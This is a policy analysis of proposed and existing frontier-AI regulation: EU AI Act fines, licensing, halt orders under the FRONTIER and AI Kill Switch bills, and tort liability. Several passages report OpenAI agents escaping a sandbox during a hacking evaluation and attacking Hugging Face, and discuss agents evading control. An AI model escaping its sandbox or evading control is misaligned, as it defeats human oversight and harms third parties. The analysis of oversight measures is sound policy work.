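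So the public learned the names of two suspected violators before the Commission had opened a formal case. The unfairness seems small here, because both companies had already disclosed the incidents.

The Commission may find it hard to impose a fine for those incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. OpenAI can also point out that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

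The European Commission may be able to fine the companies separately for their answers to it. Its *Article 101* page explains that the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, and that the same maximum applies to a failure to provide requested information. The full text, on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. If the October letters were formal requests, a company that concealed part of what happened could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for the concealment, even if the escape itself turned out to be exempt research.

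## Granting, suspending and revoking licences

A developer that needs a licence cannot release a model until the supervisor approves it. Without licensing, an attorney general who wants to punish the release of an untested model must discover the violation and prove it in court, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime. The supervisor can also attach conditions to the licence, such as regular inspections or limits on who may use the model. If the developer breaks a condition, the supervisor can revoke the licence without proving that the model has harmed anyone.

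A developer can also lose more from a suspension than from a fine. The company with $50 billion in annual revenue that gained $500 million by releasing a model 30 days early would face a maximum fine of $30 million under the FRONTIER Act. A 30-day suspension of all its models would cost it about $4.1 billion in sales. If half of those sales would have been profit, a one-in-four chance of suspension would be enough to cancel the gain.

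### What a licence would cover

Anderljung and colleagues described two stages at which a developer might need permission. A deployment licence would let it release a new model widely after showing that the model met safety standards. A development licence could require it to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks of a training run before starting it. Only a development licence would do much about the theft of models or their use inside the company.

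At either stage, the government could license the company or the activity. A company licence would work like a banking licence: the supervisor would examine the developer's security, staff and procedures, and the developer could then act without further approval as long as it met the conditions. An activity licence would cover one training run or one model. This would require more reviews, but the supervisor could withdraw a single model without disrupting the rest of the business. Company licences seem better suited to development, because poor security affects everything a developer builds. For deployment, licensing each model makes more sense, because the danger depends on what that model can do.

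The 2023 paper's closest precedent for a development licence is the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens such as the Ebola virus. Officials also run background checks on people who will have access. If they suspend a laboratory's registration, it must stop the work immediately and secure its samples.

In July 2019 the programme halted this research at Fort Detrick, home of the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, without waiting for an outbreak. Inspectors had found several failures in the laboratory's precautions, including problems with how it decontaminated its wastewater. The army said that no dangerous material had leaked outside. The laboratory resumed some of the work that November and returned to full operation the following spring.

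An AI supervisor would have a harder job than a regulator of dangerous pathogens. Officials can list the pathogens by name, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for grave risks that other rules could not contain. The evidence of danger is much stronger now. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. It is harder to say whether other rules would be inadequate, since Congress has not tried any.

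### How a developer would lose its licence

No American law licenses frontier models, so the procedure for revoking a licence would depend on the statute that created the licensing system. If that statute did not specify a procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, would supply the basic steps. An agency might need this procedure if, for example, a licensed developer released an updated model without a biological test that its licence required.

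The missed test starts the process. The supervisor has to show only that the developer broke a licence condition, which is much easier than showing that the model is dangerous. It then sends the developer written notice of the facts.

The developer must normally get a chance to show that it complied or to correct the violation, in this case by running the test. This is fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but another company might skip tests until somebody noticed. The Act lets an agency omit the notice and the second chance if the violation was wilful or if public health or safety requires it. A supervisor would still need the power to fine developers for violations they had corrected, because otherwise they could skip a test without penalty.

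If the danger is urgent, the supervisor can suspend the licence first and hold a hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer's licence without a prior hearing after his horse failed a drug test, but held that he was entitled to a prompt hearing after the suspension. An AI developer whose licence was suspended in this way could argue that it, too, is entitled to a prompt hearing.

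At a formal hearing, the supervisor would usually have to prove its case because it is asking for the order, whereas a developer applying for its first licence has to prove that it qualifies. The supervisor is therefore in the strongest position before it grants the licence. Short licence terms would help the supervisor, because the developer would have to show at each renewal that it still met the standards. The supervisor could not shut a company down just by delaying a renewal, since the Act keeps an existing licence in force while an agency considers an application that arrived on time.

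After the hearing, the head of the agency decides whether to revoke the licence, and the developer can appeal to a court. Models become outdated so quickly that an appeal could easily outlast a model's commercial life, and a temporary suspension may do more damage than final revocation.

Losing access to the model would also hurt customers, including hospitals or schools that had built software on it. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation often sells its accounts to another bank over a weekend, and most customers hardly notice. A supervisor could not easily transfer a model to a rival company, because the weights are valuable secrets and the model would be just as dangerous on the rival's computers. But it could let the developer keep serving an older, approved model, or give low-risk customers time to switch. It could also require developers to plan for this,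 as large banks must plan for their own failure. These measures would not help if the developer had published the weights.

### Whether the threat is credible

The threat of revocation deters a developer only if the developer believes the supervisor would carry it out. Closing one of the few frontier developers would disrupt its customers, further reduce competition and perhaps deprive the armed forces of a supplier.

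Bank regulators have a similar problem. They close banks that run out of money, but rarely revoke the charter (licence to operate) of a large, solvent bank for misconduct. Wells Fargo kept its charter after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Instead, from February 2018 to June 2025, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. TD Bank also kept its charter after pleading guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, but its regulator capped the size of its American retail banks.

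The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows why officials hesitate to revoke licences. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after staff destroyed documents about a client, the energy company Enron. Andersen stopped auditing public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Only four large accounting firms remained. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled for $456 million and outside monitoring.

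A threat to close OpenAI permanently would therefore be hard to believe. But a threat to suspend one model is credible, because the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June 2026. The supervisor could also copy the limit on Wells Fargo and refuse to license a developer's next model while its existing ones kept running. This would hurt a company racing its rivals, but it wouldn't cut off the company's customers.

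Officials might be too willing to suspend a developer that the President disliked. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards, with fast court review. This would help only if the court could compare how the agency had treated other developers, whose test results may be secret.

### Barring individuals

A supervisor could also punish the people who run a company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as a director or officer of a public company. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a ten-year bar in 2018. Bank regulators can ban a person from the whole industry. In January 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million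 penalty.

Bars are easier to use than revocation because the company can keep serving its customers. An AI statute would need its own version, since a bar limited to public companies would not stop someone from running a privately owned developer. Knowing in advance who was responsible would also help. Anthropic wants each developer's safety framework to identify the officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. However, a safety officer could be blamed for a release the chief executive insisted on, so the law should also cover whoever made the decision.

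### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The compulsory testing programme that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 has some features of a licence but no pass mark. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up the programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting those duties, and publishing the weights would count as deployment. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, the most that the FRONTIER Act would allow.

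The department would give developers a report on the risks it found and recommend precautions. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, and it includes no procedure for refusing or revoking permission. As worded, it would let a developer release a model that did very badly, as long as the developer had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't clearly require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model.

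Actual licences might come later. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, up to nationalisation, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would already be regulation in practice, and notes that the bill provides no new funding.

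The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* page lists two cosponsors and no further action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. S. 2938 will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

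### The case against licensing

The most common complaint is that licences protect companies that already have them. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen reported. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that companies making small custom models could not.

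American trucking shows how licensing can protect existing companies from competition. From 1935, a new interstate trucking company generally had to persuade the Interstate Commerce Commission that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1980, the number of licensed companies more than doubled within a decade. An AI statute could avoid that particular mistake by telling the supervisor to judge only safety, not whether the market needs another developer.

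Congress can also exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that exceed a computing threshold and have either more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. S. 2938 has no exemption for small companies. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above its threshold, so a start-up that adapts a large open model might need to join the programme. Sacks's objection would have some merit in that case. But an exemption based on revenue would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

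Meta's main concern is delay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is held back "even by a month" (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*). However, VandeHei and Allen noted that Anthropic recently chose to put off the initial training of its next model by six weeks. This suggests that a leading developer can survive a delay of that length, although a company that chooses when to wait is better placed than one waiting for an official. A firm deadline would limit the delay if the supervisor had enough staff to meet it.

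Licensing rules may also become outdated, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted them updated regularly with technical advice. S. 2938 would make updating hard. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

The hardest problem is deciding what a model has to do to qualify for a licence. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers a proposal to evaluate internal models before developers use them to build their successors, and asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a hazard scale, which is one possible answer. Government agencies would publish the scale within six months and base it partly on the biosafety levels for laboratories.

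An AI licence could work like a biosafety level, which sets the precautions for working with a virus without certifying that the virus is safe. The 2023 paper sketched four levels of risk that might serve as a starting point.

| Assessed risk | Example from the paper | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
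| None found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that summarises large amounts of research but has no new insights | Release it with close monitoring and limits on sharing the weights |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict how pathogens might evade them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as checks on who is using it |
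| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it secure and undeployed, and consider deleting it |

The scale would give the supervisor options between approval and refusal. Officials would still have to decide which level a model belonged to, and developers would dispute borderline cases.

### Who still backs licensing in 2026

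Among the large developers, only Microsoft still has a licensing plan on record. Pielemeier and colleagues take its position from the 2023 blueprint, which is weak evidence of what Microsoft would support now. OpenAI left licensing out of its June plan, Google prefers self-certification, and Meta rejects review before release altogether.

Amodei has moved closest to proposing a licence, though he does not call it one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes a general pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". But according to VandeHei and Allen, he suggests giving the government authority to block training or releases, and making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for companies to prove that their safeguards work before AI crosses each new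 capability threshold. This would be very close to a licence if the government had to approve the proof.

Some people outside the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Senator Adam Schiff, still want models to be approved before release. Other lawmakers would rather give the government the power to block unsafe models, as Senate negotiators wanted to do in September 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The difference matters most when the supervisor is short of staff, because an unfinished review prevents a model's release under licensing but not under a power to block.

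## Orders to halt development or deployment

A halt order is a binding instruction to stop or restrict work on a particular model. Without a licensing system, developers can train and release models without asking permission, but a supervisor can still issue a halt order when it has evidence that a model is dangerous. The supervisor therefore has to notice the danger in time and justify the order.

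No American statute specifically authorizes orders to halt AI development or deployment. An export-control letter took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, but its legal basis was foreign access to the models. Since July, several members of Congress have proposed allowing such orders on the basis of the danger AI poses.

### The July incident reaches Congress

Much of the interest in halt orders followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking skill by prompting them to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). One of the models involved was unreleased, so a law that covered only deployment could not have stopped OpenAI from using it.

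Two bills with halt powers appeared on 23 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, says it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

The other was the FRONTIER Act, which had a longer history. Seven weeks passed between its discussion draft and its introduction, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, so the incident cannot explain the whole bill. But *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by late August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking new language on model containment because of the incident.

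### An order under the FRONTIER Act, day by day

Suppose again that a developer's staff find that an unreleased model can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen, but the company still plans to release it next month. Section 8 of the July bill, in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use if any of these presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

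The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. There would be time for that with a month left before the release. In a more urgent case, the Secretary could skip this step but would have to explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order.

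The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It would have to describe the source of the danger, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. If the developer could remove the danger, for example by adding a safeguard, the order would have to specify how.

The table shows the latest date for each step if the developer contests the order.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
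| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the case, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses no more than seven days after the decision.

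At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information for a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer.

A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the danger has passed or the developer has met its conditions.

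These deadlines also constrain the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any request for a hearing. If the Secretary decides too late, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary would need materially different facts to issue a second one against the same activity.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, unless the developer had a constitutional claim. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Commerce kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Under this bill, a dispute of that length could end before any judge had considered the evidence.

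Defying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The developer in the earlier example gained about $17 million a day from releasing its model early, so it would still make money if it ignored the order and paid the maximum for a single violation. The bill's other penalties are stronger deterrents. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs someone else to break it, potentially including the chief executive, could go to prison for up to ten years. The US Attorney General could also ask for an injunction, and the court would have to grant it once the government showed that a violation had happened or was about to happen.

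### Other versions of the power

Lieu's bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to issue shutdown orders, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would have to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the whole system down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company without these capabilities could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day.

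This duty fills a gap in the FRONTIER Act. A developer that has never practised shutting down a model may discover in an emergency that copies are running in several data centres, or that its own security tools depend on the model. The kill-switch bill would also require companies to keep forensic records, including model weights, so that investigators could work out what happened.

Homeland Security could match its response to the threat, from slowing a model down to shutting it off completely. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, Roll Call reported. CISA is a sensible choice for hacking, but its expertise in pathogens is less obvious.

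The bill would generally cover systems that used more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A well-funded start-up with a dangerous model but no sales might therefore fall outside the bill. That could not happen under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, because its halt power has no revenue threshold.

The SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The danger would have to be serious and immediate. The sponsors promised due process, and in November they were still asking experts for advice on the text.

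Rep. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act includes corrective orders, which direct a developer to fix a problem. Section 8 of the July version has no separate corrective power, although a partial suspension can have much the same effect. For example, the Secretary could forbid a developer to run hacking tests until it installs a better sandbox. A separate corrective power would be most useful for problems that are serious but not yet emergencies. The revision would also introduce civil penalties for near misses, according to the Bureau of AI, which publishes guidance on managing AI risks.

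Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding. Although the Act uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can be fined. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. To owe that much for a single violation, a developer would have to defy an order for 150 days under the FRONTIER Act or 75 days under the kill-switch bill.

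California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. They would also require developers to have verified protocols for containing risks. The governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January, but California has not decided who would give the orders.

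| Law or proposal | Who would act | When | Maximum penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison if wilful |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026 bill) | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | $20 million a day |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | European Commission | When it considers action necessary and appropriate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
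| California recommendations (November 2026) | Not settled | An emergency | Not settled |

### What counts as an imminent catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere don't count.

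The pathogen model, the case that existing agencies could not handle, fits this definition well. The developer's own tests would show that it gave a novice help that was not publicly available, and an epidemic could easily kill more than 50 people. The planned release would make the danger imminent. Once officials had seen the test results, they could issue an order within days.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, so the incident fell into a listed category, but the Secretary would still have needed to show a risk of harm on a much larger scale. The government could have argued that agents able to break into one company by accident might break into a hospital network or a power grid next time. OpenAI could have replied that harm was no longer imminent because it had ended the test and was strengthening its safeguards.

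The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk" would help the government in that argument. Read literally, it requires the risk to be present, but the catastrophe could be years away. Almost any model with a dangerous capability would then qualify from the day its developer finished training it. A judge might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and Congress could prevent the dispute by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

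The Bureau of AI makes a similar complaint about California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger". It points out that both standards require judgment rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a list of test scores would miss dangers nobody thought to test for. But Congress could name a few events that would normally justify an order, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, while still allowing orders in response to other events.

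The FRONTIER Act takes a small step towards objective tests. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that uses them. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who published none would never have to prepare an assessment. The bill would be stronger if it required CAISI's scientists to write the methods by a fixed date.

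A halt order is also likely to come too late to stop an escaped agent, which can do a lot of damage in an hour. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the Secretary then has to evaluate the report. Only the developer, or whoever runs the computers, is likely to stop an escape while it is happening. A halt order is more useful for preventing a repeat and for slower dangers such as a planned release.

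### Unreleased models, copied weights and customers

Section 8 covers both development and internal use, so the Secretary could stop a training run or forbid a company's staff to use a model. The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is designed for products on the market, and the AI Act's exemption for research makes that power harder to use against a model that has never been released.

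But the American bill has its own gap, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a run had not yet reached that number, the developer could argue that there was no frontier model to halt. Congress probably didn't intend this, since a company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a run meant to exceed that number.

Officials would also struggle to check whether a company was obeying an order restricting internal use of a model. Customers notice when a public chatbot disappears, but nobody outside the company can tell whether researchers are still running a forbidden model. Resident inspectors or data centre logs would help. The threat of prison would also help, because hiding a violation would require several employees to keep quiet about a crime.

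A complete ban on internal use could make matters worse if it stopped staff from finding out what was wrong with the model. The Secretary can avoid this by limiting an order to certain people, purposes or means of access. A sensible order might let a small team study the model on isolated computers and forbid all other internal use.

Copies held by others are much harder to control. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert" with them. That would probably include a cloud company that offers the model under a contract with the developer. It would not include someone who downloaded the weights and runs them independently, or someone who stole them. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but only when someone bound by the order makes or uses them.

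Regulators would need to act before a model's weights are published. After that, a halt order could do little more than stop the developer from distributing more copies. Developers also cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so under the kill-switch bill CISA would have to exempt open models from its shutdown duty or, in effect, forbid companies to publish the weights of the most powerful ones.

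A halt order, like a suspended licence, could hurt customers, such as a hospital that uses the model to flag dangerous drug combinations or a utility that uses it to predict electricity demand. Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to consider these users. The Secretary could exempt them from the order or give the developer time to move them to an older model, but only if the developer could tell its customers apart. In June, a restriction on some of Anthropic's users led to a shutdown for all of them because Anthropic could not sort them by nationality. Lieu's requirement that developers be able to suspend particular accounts and uses would make narrow orders more practical.

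Customers can also prepare for a halt. The Bureau of AI advises organisations to record how they would disable each important AI system, how long that would take and what else would stop working, and then to rehearse the shutdown. A hospital that had done this could return to its old software or to manual checks. A supervisor could ask developers to list the customers whose failure would endanger lives, so that officials would know whom to exempt before signing an order.

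### Political misuse and the exclusivity clause

The Commerce Secretary, who serves at the President's pleasure, would hold the power alone. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. A Secretary who wanted to punish a developer for criticising the President could issue a provisional order just before a major release. That could delay the release by 45 days, during which rivals might overtake the company. Even if the evidence was weak, no judge could rule so before a final order unless the company had a constitutional claim.

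The public might not see the evidence either. The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The copies for the congressional committees are a useful safeguard because the committees include members of both parties, though the details could be in a classified annex.

The delay of up to 45 days before court review seems too long. Officials who need to act within hours should not have to wait for a judge, but that doesn't justify delaying review for so long. Congress could let a court review a provisional order within a week, in private if necessary, and ask only whether the Secretary had some credible evidence of the danger. The order could stay in force until the court rules.

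A Secretary could also misuse the power by not acting. The bill says that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so he or she could ignore a private verifier's warning about a politically favoured developer. Even without favouritism, officials may hesitate to stop a valuable product, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Requiring the Secretary to answer each warning in writing, and to send a copy to the same committees, would make inaction harder to hide.

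The bill would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as the summary from Rep. Trahan's office confirms. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. The clause is broad enough that it might cover informal pressure on a company to delay a release.

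The clause would not necessarily have prevented the June letter to Anthropic. It applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for a restriction, and Commerce's letter cited provisions on emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. An official who wanted to avoid section 8's procedures could give a different reason, and the developer would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason was not the real one. The clause also doesn't cover smaller dangers, so other agencies could still use whatever powers they had if, for example, a model posed a risk of injuring 40 people.

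The FRONTIER Act and the kill-switch bill conflict as written. Under the exclusivity clause, no other law authorises such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without linking them, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security during an emergency could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

The clause binds only federal officials, so it does not apply to states. The July bill's separate preemption clause does not mention shutdown orders, so California could argue that its own emergency power would survive the FRONTIER Act. A developer would probably reply that a state can't halt a model after the Commerce Secretary has reviewed the same evidence and decided to let it run.

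## Liability for developers who skip required assessments

A halt order can stop a dangerous model from hurting more people, but it doesn't compensate anyone already hurt. In the United States, compensation comes mainly from tort law, the body of mostly state law under which people sue those who injure them.

A developer that skips a required assessment could owe a civil penalty for the omission itself, whether or not the model ever harms anyone. Anthropic, for example, wants an agency to be able to seek penalties for "failure to conduct required evaluations". The developer could also owe damages, but only to people who can trace their injuries to something it did. Damages therefore depend on the harm, not on how many tests the developer skipped. Skipping a single test before a disaster might lead to billions in damages, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation in California.

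### A skipped test and an outbreak

Suppose a statute requires developers to test new models for biological risk before release, and a developer skips the test to release its model sooner. A man with no scientific training uses the model to make a pathogen and releases it in a railway station. Sixty people fall ill. The man has no money, so one of the victims sues the developer.

For an ordinary negligence claim, she has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable developer, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered harm the law compensates. Her month in hospital satisfies the last requirement.

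Duty is harder to establish. Courts generally expect companies not to create unreasonable risks of physical injury, even to strangers, but they are reluctant to hold one person responsible for controlling another. OpenAI has argued along these lines in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company said it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

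The teacher would probably struggle most with causation, which has two parts. First, she has to show that she would not have been injured if the developer had run the test. That depends on whether the test would have found the danger, whether the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back, and whether the man would have failed without this model. If the chances are 80%, 80% and 70%, each is more likely than not, but the chance that all three are true is only about 45%, and she needs more than 50%. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but a judge who finds the argument too speculative can dismiss the case before they hear it.

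The second part, proximate cause, is whether the connection is close enough to make the developer responsible. The developer would argue that the man's crime broke the chain of causation. That argument helped fertiliser companies when victims of the 1993 World Trade Center and 1995 Oklahoma City bombings sued them. Federal appeals courts rejected both claims.

However, a crime doesn't usually break the chain of causation if the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that crime. In 2005 a New York jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68% responsible for the 1993 bombing. An internal report had warned in 1985 that terrorists could park a car bomb in the underground garage. The state's highest court overturned the result in 2011, but on the ground of governmental immunity. A biological-risk test exists because somebody might try to make a weapon, so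 the teacher would have a better argument than the fertiliser plaintiffs.

The best evidence against the Port Authority was its own report. A developer that skips a required assessment never creates such a document, so under ordinary negligence law it may be better off than if it had done the assessment.

Negligence per se partly corrects this by treating the violation of a safety statute as a breach of duty, so the jury doesn't have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. The statute must normally aim to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm she suffered. A requirement to test for biological risks would qualify, but a duty to register an office address would not. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut, while some other states treat it only as evidence of negligence.

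The developer might cite a 1926 case in which New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a licence did not show that the treatment was careless. The teacher could answer that a test can reveal a danger, whereas a licence doesn't make a treatment safer. Even if she won that point, the doctrine would establish only that the developer had breached its duty, and her chance of proving causation would still be 45%.

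Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but they do not appear to have applied it to training or releasing an AI model. If they did, the teacher would have to link her injury to the model, not to the missing test, so the first two uncertainties would disappear and her chance would rise to 70%. But the developer would owe her the same amount even if it had run every test.

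A presumption of causation requires a developer that skipped a test to prove that the test wouldn't have prevented the harm. The California Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool. The motel had provided neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that state law required in place of one. Nobody saw the accident, so the family couldn't prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. The court shifted the burden of proof to the motel, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that skips a test likewise deprives its victims of the evidence the test would have produced.

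| Issue in the teacher's case | Negligence | Negligence per se | Strict liability | Presumption of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the developer have tested? | She must prove it | The statute settles it | Irrelevant | The statute settles it |
| Would the test have found the danger? | She must prove it | She must prove it | Irrelevant | Developer must disprove it |
| Would the developer have acted on the result? | She must prove it | She must prove it | Irrelevant | Developer must disprove it |
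| Did the man need this model? | She must prove it | She must prove it | She must prove it | She must prove it |
| Chance that she can show factual causation | 45% | 45% | 70% | 70%, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |

None of the four rules removes the argument about the man's crime, though a statute written to prevent misuse would weaken it.

The presumption would be fairer to AI developers than it was to the motel, because a developer can still run the missing test after the accident. If the model passes, the developer has a good defence. A legislature that adopted the presumption should also require developers to keep the weights of every model they release, because no one can run the test without them.

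### Whether a model is a product

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. A design is usually defective if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, and a product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. The victim doesn't always have to prove carelessness, but she must show that what hurt her was a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out.

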